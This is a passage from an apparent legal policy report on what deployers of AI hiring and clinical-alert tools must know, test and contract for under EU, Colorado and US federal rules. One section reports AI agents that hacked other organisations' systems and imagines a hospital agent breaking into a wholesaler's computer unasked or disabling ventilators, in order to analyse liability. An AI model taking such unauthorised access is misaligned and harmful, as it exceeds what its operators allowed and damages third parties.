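The applicant's better claim is under discrimination law, and it may not be limited to the employer. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. If that theory succeeds, an applicant could sue the integrator of the résumé tool directly without proving that the tool is a product.

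## What statutes require of deployers

A discrimination claim like the one against Workday begins after employers have turned applicants away. The European Union's AI Act and a new Colorado statute apply earlier, with requirements for employers before and during their use of a system, and regulators can enforce both laws even if nobody sues. But neither law imposes a general duty on deployers to investigate a tool before using it, and both rely heavily on what the developer or integrator has told deployers.

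### The AI Act's duties during use

Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including analysing and filtering job applications, so the résumé tool qualifies. Under Article 6(1), a system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under existing EU product law. Software that warns nurses about deteriorating patients is usually a medical device of that kind, so the alert tool probably qualifies too.

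Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the alert tool's instructions require notes in full sentences, a hospital whose nurses abbreviate everything is breaking the instructions and probably the input-data duty as well. The hospital has to judge for itself whether the tool suits its notes if the instructions don't mention abbreviations.

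The deployer must keep for at least six months any logs that the system generates automatically and that the deployer controls. An employer using the résumé tool must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

Article 26(5) contains the most important duty for a deployer that doesn't know about a hazard. A deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the regulator and either the provider or the distributor. Serious incidents trigger a further duty to report. A risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so the hospital does not have to suspend the alert tool every time the tool misses a patient.

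The Act does not define "reason to consider", but the phrase reads much like the American Restatement's "reason to know". The six nurses' reports in one folder would very likely meet that standard. A single report might too, since the deployer needs reason to consider only that the tool *may* present a risk. A hospital that collects no reports can't defend itself by saying it had none, because failing to monitor is itself a violation.

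However, the instructions determine much of what the deployer monitors. A provider that leaves the dropped negations out of the instructions gives the hospital no reason to watch for them. The duty to suspend applies only to risks from using the system as instructed, so a hospital that abbreviates against the instructions must first correct its own practice. Article 26(5) has no express exception for a tool that does more good than harm. A hospital might reasonably think its patients are safer with a flawed alert tool than with none, but it would have to argue that the risk was still acceptable for the tool's purpose to keep using it.

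A large company that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when the facts change.

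This assessment requirement is the closest the Act comes to making a deployer think about hazards in advance, but it covers neither of the two hypothetical cases. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a résumé tool is not covered. A public hospital is covered only for the uses listed in Annex III, and the alert tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. The hospital would need an assessment if it used the résumé tool to hire nurses.

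The deployer must take the provider's information into account when describing the specific harms, so anything the provider omits can easily be missing from the assessment too. The penalties are also weaker, because the Act's €15 million fines cover violations of Article 26 but not of Article 27. National law determines the punishment for skipping an assessment.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

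A provider's duties are much heavier. They include managing the system's risks, writing its technical documentation and having its compliance assessed before sale. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on these duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.
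- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could easily surprise an employer. If a recruiter starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, the employer has arguably become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it wrote no software. It would then have to document and test a system whose model it can't inspect. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and no right to the developer's help.

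### The new European dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems, such as the résumé tool, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for systems that fall under existing product law, such as the alert tool, start on 2 August 2028. Orrick attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards.

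If the integrator puts the résumé tool on the EU market before December 2027, the duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A tool built on a language model will probably change a good deal within a few years, but an employer that isn't told about the changes may not realise its duties have begun.

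The amendments also weaken an excuse that an employer might give, that privacy law's special protection of health data stops it from checking whether the tool marks down people who have been ill. Orrick explains that the Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, and that the amendments extend this permission. The processing must be strictly necessary, and whoever does it must first consider using less sensitive or synthetic data. The extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

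### Colorado's first attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive AI statute in any American state. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. An employer using the résumé tool would have had to consider whether its rankings disadvantaged women or disabled people, even if the integrator had never raised the subject.

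Governor Jared Polis signed the act but criticised its "complex compliance regime" and formed a working group to revise it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The result was Senate Bill 26-189, which he signed on 14 May 2026.

The duties in Colorado's 2024 act seem to have been on the books since the summer. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) gives the act's start date as 30 June 2026, and the new act does not replace it until 1 January 2027. People often say the 2024 act never took effect, which is true in practice because only the attorney general could enforce it and a court order prevents that.

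The order came from a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. In April 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the 2024 act. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the judge ordered him not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the court has not ruled by January, the new act will take effect with enforcement suspended in the same way. Because the order depends on when a violation happened, the attorney general apparently could not later pursue an employer for ignoring the act during this period.

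### What the new Colorado act keeps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. It applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A tool that ranks applicants would normally qualify.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. The reviewer may not default to the tool's output and must have enough information to understand its "material limitations" and the main factors behind it. This gives the employer an indirect reason to find out about its tool, because without that information it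 has nothing to give the reviewer.

The act does very little for the hospital's patients. It exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and it exempts most health-care providers from nearly all of its requirements except those covering decisions about employment and financial assistance. A hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

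#### Documentation and its limits

The developer of a covered tool must give each deployer a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the known categories of its training data, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for use and monitoring. If the developer withholds information the deployer needs for its own disclosures, it must say so. It must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time.

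Under the act, anyone who sells a covered tool is a developer, so the résumé tool's integrator has to write these documents. The language model's developer has a weaker obligation, if any. A component maker is a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a covered tool, and not if somebody integrated the component without its "actual knowledge". Even a model developer that knows about the résumé tool may not owe anyone a document, because developers owe documents to deployers of a covered tool "developed by the developer". The model's developer built only a component, and the integrator is not a deployer. On a literal reading, then, the one company that has tested the model for the gap penalty does not have to tell the integrator about it, and the integrator can truthfully give the employer a document that leaves it out.

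#### Sharing the blame

The new act creates no right to sue, but it affects lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Courts must decide what share of the fault belongs to the deployer and what share to the developer. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds that the integrator knew about the gap penalty and hid it, while the employer ignored several complaints. If the court puts 70% of the fault on the integrator and each company pays only its own share, the employer pays $30,000. An employer that had asked the integrator about gaps and received a false answer might pay much less, although the act does not require employers to ask.

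A developer is not liable under these provisions for uses it did not intend, document, market or contract for. If the integrator sold its tool for ranking applicants and the employer used it to choose whom to lay off, the employer alone would be at fault for the layoffs.

The act also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for another company's part in discrimination. If the integrator's contract made a small employer pay for any discrimination claim, whoever caused it, that term would no longer protect the integrator in Colorado. An employer also can't make the integrator pay for the employer's own carelessness. Both can still buy insurance. However, a developer may keep its indemnity if it supplied the required documents and its customer used the tool in an unintended way.

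#### Enforcement and the draft rules

Only the attorney general enforces the notice, documentation and review duties. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks it can correct, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

His department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding and asks for a delay of at least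 twelve months. The Chamber also wants "knowing" and "repeated" to cover only systemic or uncorrected violations, which would give an employer a chance to fix an isolated error even if it had known about it.

A draft bill under negotiation in the U.S. Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

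### What each knowledge standard demands

The European and Colorado statutes use four different phrases for what a company knows, and they demand very different amounts of work:

| Phrase | Where it appears | Whose knowledge counts | What inquiry it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" limitations and risks | Colorado's documentation duty | The developer's | None. The developer passes on what it has already found |
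| "Reason to consider" that use may present a risk | AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer's | To draw reasonable conclusions from the information it has. A separate duty requires it to monitor |
| "Knows or reasonably should know" that an update is likely to affect results | Colorado's definition of a material update | The developer's | Reasonable checks on what the update changes |
| "Actual knowledge" that a component is in a covered tool | Colorado's exclusion for component makers | The component maker's | None |

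Only the European phrase concerns what a deployer knows about a hazard. Colorado's 2024 act would have added another, "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which a deployer has to do some investigating to identify. The new act instead focuses on developers, mostly on what they already know. A developer that never tests for a gap penalty has no known limitation to report, though it may still have to examine an update more carefully than it examined the original product.

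"Actual knowledge" is the hardest standard to prove. In *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee had received documents about his retirement plan's investments but did not remember reading them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that receiving a document does not give a person actual knowledge of its contents. The Court added that evidence of willful blindness might still support a finding of actual knowledge. The case concerned a federal pension statute, so Colorado courts don't have to follow it, but it suggests how they might reason. A model developer would probably not have actual knowledge of the résumé tool just because a recruitment-software firm was one of its thousands of customers. It might have that knowledge if its managers had guessed what the firm was building and told the sales staff not to ask.

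### The Senate's proposal on hacking by AI agents

In the autumn of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations' systems, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors under the current law must show that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the hospital's supply-ordering agent broke into a wholesaler's computer without anyone asking it to, both the hospital and the agent's developer would have a good defence.

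Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as holding makers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

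The two descriptions of the operator's standard would give the hospital different duties. If recklessness is enough, the hospital could be liable for giving the agent staff passwords after reading about similar break-ins and deciding not to worry. If the hospital must know that its agent will cause damage, it is liable only if it had very specific warnings or was willfully blind. In 葉's account, the developer's standard is lower, which makes sense because the developer can test what the agent is capable of. But "should have known" is the language of negligence, and American law seldom imposes serious criminal penalties for negligence alone.

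Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that current law may cover AI companies. On this view, only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say that it didn't know agents would do that. This argument seems insufficient under a statute that requires knowledge. A company can know that agents sometimes break into other computers without believing that its own agent is about to break into a particular one, and courts applying the willful blindness doctrine have required belief in the specific fact. Kajunju's argument would work better under a recklessness standard.

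LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September, proposed going further by letting injured people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. They would be strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. If a hospital's AI agent disabled another hospital's ventilators, neither the hospital using the agent nor the developer could then plead ignorance.

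The Senate proposal is not law, and reports differ on whether the senators had introduced it by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it. Roll Call reports that Hawley's position is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, so the proposal's prospects are probably poor.

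### Whether deployers should carry these duties

Industry groups object that duties like Colorado's cost too much and allow too little time for compliance. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups, along with worries about conflicts with existing law.

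The duties may often fail to produce useful information, which makes the money and time they take matter more. An employer that had to assess the résumé tool's risks would start from its suppliers' documents, and if those left out the gap penalty, the assessment probably would too. The employer would then have spent several weeks rewriting other companies' claims, and might trust the tool more as a result. Cobbe, Veale and Singh's doubts about risk-management laws also apply here.

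The argument for deployer duties is that nobody else will examine how the tool performs for this employer. Suppose the employer interviews 190 of 1,600 applicants without employment gaps (about 12%) but only 10 of 400 with gaps (2.5%). The difference doesn't prove that the tool is at fault, since the two groups may differ in other ways, but it is an obvious reason to ask the integrator about it. The employer can calculate these rates in an afternoon from résumés and interview lists it already has, while the developer can't because it has never seen the interview lists.

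Missing information is therefore a strong objection to making deployers explain the model, but a weak one to making them count their own results. Article 26 mostly requires things within deployers' reach, such as monitoring, suitable input data and saved logs. A duty can also help a deployer get information from others. A small employer that asks a vendor about employment gaps may receive only marketing material, but it has a better chance of getting a real answer if it can't lawfully use the product without one.

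Colorado's 2024 act would have pushed the employer towards counting its rejections, because the employer could hardly assess the risk of discrimination each year without looking at whom it had rejected. The new act relies on individual complaints, and a reviewer who examines one rejected applicant's file may find the decision defensible. Each of the other 389 applicants with gaps could get the same answer without anyone noticing the pattern. Consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) have urged the attorney general to strengthen his rules, but he can only implement the act, so he can't restore the impact assessments that the legislature removed. An employer that wants to avoid a discrimination suit still has a good reason to count, though Colorado will no longer require it.

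## What a deployer can ask, test and put in the contract

An employer can count its rejections only after its tool has ranked people, but a hospital can't reasonably wait for its alert tool to miss patients, so it has to do much of its checking before the tool pages anyone. No statute sets out a full procedure for these checks. The steps below combine ordinary good practice with what federal buyers and bank supervisors already recommend.

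### Eight steps for the alert tool

1. Define the use. The hospital writes down which wards will use the tool, how their nurses write notes, and what staff will do differently once they have it. A missed page matters much less if nurses still check every patient hourly than if the tool replaces some of those checks.
2. Identify the model. The integrator names the underlying model and version, and explains who runs it and whether the version can change without notice.
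3. Request existing test results. The hospital asks for the integrator's results and the developer's, and adds specific questions, such as whether anyone has tested the model on abbreviated notes.
4. Test on local data. The hospital runs the tool on old notes about patients whose outcomes it knows.
5. Check results by patient group. It compares missed patients by age, sex, ethnicity and first language, and also by ward and shift.
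6. Run a limited trial. At first the tool runs silently, and staff compare the pages it would have sent with what happened. Then it pages one ward, where nurses keep up their usual checks.
7. Set conditions for stopping. The hospital might decide to switch the tool off after two missed patients whose notes the model misread, or after any unannounced change of model. It should settle this before the trial and name someone who can do it at night.
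8. Record the decision. The record covers what the hospital tested, on which version, which questions nobody answered, and who decided to go ahead and why.

The early steps make the later ones easier. A hospital that learns about dropped negations in step 3 can focus its local test on them. Without the model's name from step 2, it can't tell whether a published warning applies to its tool.

If the integrator won't answer, the hospital can still buy the tool, but it should treat the answer as unknown and perhaps use the tool only where nurses would catch a missed page anyway.

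### What 300 test cases can find

Suppose the hospital runs the tool on 300 old notes chosen at random, and a nurse who checks the results finds no misreadings. The true error rate may still be above zero, but the hospital can be 95% confident that it is below about 1%. If the tool misread 1% of notes, it would process 300 without an error only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. For any test of n cases that finds no errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

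An error rate below 1% may not be good enough. Suppose the tool misreads one note in 10,000 and the hospital's nurses write 500 notes a day. The tool will make a mistake about every 20 days, but the chance of seeing one in a test of 300 notes is only about 3% (1 − 0.9999^300).

| Notes tested at random | Upper bound on the error rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|
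| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

At three minutes a note, a nurse would need 15 hours to check 300 notes and 1,500 hours to check 30,000. The arithmetic in the table also holds only if the test notes resemble future ones. If five nurses wrote all 300, or if the integrator has since changed the model, the hospital has learned less than the table suggests.

Smaller groups are even harder to test. If only 30 of the 300 notes concern patients who need an interpreter, finding no errors in those notes still leaves an upper bound of nearly 10% on the error rate for that group. Or suppose the hospital tests the tool on 300 patients who got worse, and it misses 24 of the 240 who speak English (10%) and 9 of the 60 who do not (15%). A gap at least that big would appear about a quarter of the time even if the tool worked equally well for both groups. The hospital can't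 tell from this result whether the tool is biased or fair, so it should collect more cases from the smaller group.

A hint from the developer can make a hospital's test far more likely to find a fault. Suppose one note in 200 is heavily abbreviated and contains a "not", and the model drops the negation in one of every 50 such notes. The overall error rate is then one in 10,000. A random sample of 300 notes will typically contain only one or two of the dangerous kind, so the hospital has a 3% chance of seeing the fault. If the developer has told the hospital what to look for, it can search its archive for 300 of the dangerous notes and test the model on those. Its chance of seeing the fault is then more than 99%, which is higher than it would be with a random sample of 30,000.

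A hospital can guess some of the likely faults without help. An experienced nurse could suggest that abbreviations and negations might cause trouble, and a good test includes hard cases like these along with random ones. But for a rare fault with a trigger that nobody at the hospital would think of, the hospital depends on the developer, the integrator or another customer that has already run into it.

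### The Epic sepsis model

Local testing is much better at finding common faults. The best-known example is a test of a model that the records-software company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays.

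Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's sepsis model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. That may be fair, but it also means a hospital that used the model without tuning it could not rely on Epic's figures.

A hospital could have noticed the problem with fewer than 38,000 stays. Among 50 patients with sepsis, the model would probably have missed about 33.

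The first step in testing a tool is to define what it is for. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that a sepsis prediction model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so a hospital that counted late alerts as successes could have approved a tool that mostly repeated its doctors' suspicions.

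### Warranties and disclaimers

A hospital can use the contract to get information it can't produce itself, and to decide who pays if that information is wrong. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every American state has adopted, a seller that has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose, and that the buyer is relying on its expertise, implicitly promises that the goods will suit that purpose. Vendors usually disclaim this promise, and courts disagree about whether a software subscription counts as goods. The hospital is safer with an express warranty, for example that the tool correctly reads notes written with the hospital's list of approved abbreviations.

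Under the Code, if a seller insists that the buyer examine the goods and the buyer refuses, the buyer loses its implied warranties against any defect that the examination should have revealed. A hospital that turned down a trial for lack of time could lose its claim this way even if it never suspected a fault.

Many vendors will warrant only that they know of no serious faults, a promise an integrator can make honestly without ever having asked the developer. The hospital should instead ask the integrator to warrant that it has asked the developer what faults the system is known to have in reading clinical notes, and that it has passed on the full answer. If the integrator refuses, that is some evidence of how much it knows.

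If the hospital accepts a disclaimer of accuracy, as Rite Aid did, it is less likely to recover its losses and has more reason to test the system.

### Testing rights and change notices

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. Lawyers call these "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. Such a clause could stop one hospital from warning another about a tool that tested poorly. A broader ban on "benchmarking" might prevent the hospital from testing the tool at all, so it should negotiate an exception for patient safety before it signs.

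The U.S. General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a contract clause that gives the government much better rights. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases of language models and products in which they are an important feature. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use of the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which would include a vendor's ban on testing.

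A clause for government AI contracts requires the contractor to make its best efforts to let the government test the system as configured for its actual users. A good result on a separate demonstration copy without the integrator's added instructions would be weak evidence about the system those users get. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause to private buyers as a starting point for their own negotiations, and suggests using the right to test during the pilot, while the buyer can still walk away.

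Under the clause, if a change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying the problem, which could be long after the change itself. If the contractor plans to replace the model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one.

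Fifteen days gives a hospital few new cases to test on. If 40 patients a month get worse on its wards, it will see about 20 of them in that time, and catching all 20 would only show that the miss rate is probably below 14%. The hospital would do better to rerun the 300 cases from its original test, if it kept them.

An integrator can't promise more notice than it gets, so if another company controls the model's retirement, the integrator only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the replacement. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November. An integrator that took the full five business days would have left its customers about seven and a half weeks to test a replacement.

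The clause may not cover the company that knows most about the model. As Wiley explains, contractors must pass its requirements on to subcontractors, but a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had argued that "[o]bligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download doesn't handle the data, unlike one that runs the model on its own servers, so it would owe the government nothing under the clause even if it had found the dropped negations itself.

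### Audit rights and indemnities

An audit right lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records. Large vendors often refuse to grant one, and a small hospital may have nobody able to use it. A right to receive specific documents, such as each new test report, is easier to negotiate and probably more useful. An audit right against the integrator doesn't cover the developer's records unless the integrator's contract with the developer contains a matching right.

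An indemnity makes the vendor cover the buyer's legal losses, but vendors often limit it to copyright claims or cap it at a year's fees. If the hospital pays $60,000 a year for the alert tool and a patient's family wins $2 million from the hospital, an indemnity capped at a year's fees leaves the hospital to pay $1.94 million. Many indemnities also exclude customers that ignored the instructions, and none is worth much if the vendor goes bankrupt. Some may be unenforceable. Colorado, for example, voids certain indemnities for discrimination.

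Even a generous indemnity does not protect patients directly. Because the integrator would have to pay for mistakes, it might be more careful, but the hospital might be less careful. A hospital that can negotiate only one or two terms should probably choose disclosure of known faults and notice of changes, because those give it a chance to prevent injuries.

### Federal buyers

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-22, contains the main American rules on how agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. The White House list of such memoranda showed no replacement by early July 2026.

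Agencies must test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards. For independent evaluations, an agency must use its own data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. The vendor should not have access to the test data, because it could adjust the product to pass. The vendor must give the agency the access and time needed for testing. The vendor can do the testing instead if it reports the results in enough detail for somebody else to verify or reproduce them, where practicable.

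The memorandum encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to make them restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and should decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Contracts must not prohibit an agency from disclosing test results internally, but the memorandum does not guarantee the agency's right to share them with anyone else.

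A veterans' hospital buying the alert tool would have to follow these rules, while a private hospital could adopt them voluntarily. The rules also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, even though an assistant inside a word processor could misread a nurse's notes just as badly. The GSA clause, by contrast, expressly covers AI-enabled document tools.

A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), mainly concerns whether language models are truthful and politically neutral. It requires agencies to request several of the developer's documents, including a summary of the model that often covers identified risks. If an agency needs more and its vendor did not develop the model, it can ask the vendor to disclose any instructions and filters the vendor has added. A hospital could ask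 its integrator for the same disclosure.

The second memorandum also acknowledges the supply-chain problem. Sources closer to the developer can usually provide more information, and an agency that buys through a reseller or integrator depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The memorandum tells agencies to take this into account but gives them no power over a developer that refuses.

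### Banks and exporters

American banks have had detailed advice on checking other companies' models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced that advice. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators, recommends that banks validate a vendor's model, usually before first use. Banks should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The same principles apply even if a bank can't see the vendor's code or data.

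However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It gives a bank several pages of advice on validating a statistical credit score it has bought, but for a language model bought to read loan applications, it refers the bank to its own general risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, says that generative AI and AI agents are still subject to regulators' general expectations about risk, and that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

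The exclusion makes some sense, because it is harder to check a chatbot's conversation against a correct answer than to check a predicted default against whether the borrower defaulted. But the exclusion seems too broad when it covers a language model that produces a score, because a bank can compare those scores with repayments however the model arrived at them.

Banks also face less pressure to follow the new guidance. It is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Under the 2011 version, regulators expected banks to require evidence from vendors about how a product was developed, and expected vendors to supply test results and explain the product's limitations. Regulators now encourage banks to understand these things but do not tell them to demand the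 evidence.

Export control has the most direct rule against avoiding information. An exporter's legal duties can depend on what it knows about a customer, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", as the law firm MassPoint quotes the regulations. Exporters must look for red flags. Training slides from BIS, the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, include a customer that wants a product without knowing how it performs and one that declines routine installation or training.

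An exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case it has to inquire and then reconsider all the information it has. Either way, it must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach it in the normal course of business. The guidance's example is a company that tells its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use the product. Such a policy does not protect the company, and usually makes its position worse if the government brings a case.

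A hospital would break a rule like this if it told nurses to stop reporting missed pages, or told the integrator to stop sending test reports. A developer would break it by forbidding its sales staff to ask what integrators were building. Such a rule would be easy to follow because it requires no testing or expertise. It is also much weaker than M-25-22, which requires an agency to test even a product that nobody has complained about.

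### What hospitals and cities do

Many hospitals do not test predictive models on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated their accuracy on the hospital's own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to evaluate their models.

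The 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues look better, but they may not be comparable because they include hospitals that had evaluated only some of their models. Neither survey measured how good the evaluations were, so a hospital that looked at 20 charts could give the same answer as one that repeated the Michigan study.

In city governments, by contrast, an AI tool may get no review at all. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Cities usually scrutinise vendors when they invite competing bids, but departments also get AI through small purchases, free trials and updates to software they already have, which can bypass that review. Some employees also struggled to get vendors to explain how their products worked or how well they performed.

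Nineteen interviews can't establish how often this happens, and cities with staff to oversee AI purchases are probably more careful than most. But the same thing could easily happen in a hospital. If the records-software company adds an alert tool in a routine update, the hospital may never decide to buy it, so the eight steps never begin. A hospital can partly prevent this by requiring vendors to announce new AI features and leave them switched off until someone approves them.

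### What a small deployer can do

A ten-person company or a rural clinic can't follow all of this, but it can run some of the most useful checks. A small employer with the résumé tool could take 40 résumés and make a copy of each, adding a two-year gap and changing nothing else. If the tool ignores gaps, any small differences in score should favour the copy about as often as the original. If the copy scores lower in 31 of the 40 pairs, the employer has strong evidence of a penalty, because chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 1,000 tries. The test takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

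The employer can also write to the integrator and ask which model the tool uses, what faults the integrator knows about, whether it has asked the developer about them, and whether it will announce changes. One small customer may get a poor answer, but an integrator that gets the same questions from fifty customers has more reason to prepare a proper reply. Members of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, share a standard form on which vendors describe their AI products, so a small town doesn't have to write its own.

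Small deployers can also test together. If 100 hospitals each test 300 random notes and combine their results, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 notes. They should expect about three failures in the 30,000 notes, so nearly all of the hospitals would learn of the fault only from the others. The hospitals must use the same version of the model and be free to share what they find, so confidentiality terms are a problem here too. A joint purchasing organisation could negotiate those terms once for all of its members.

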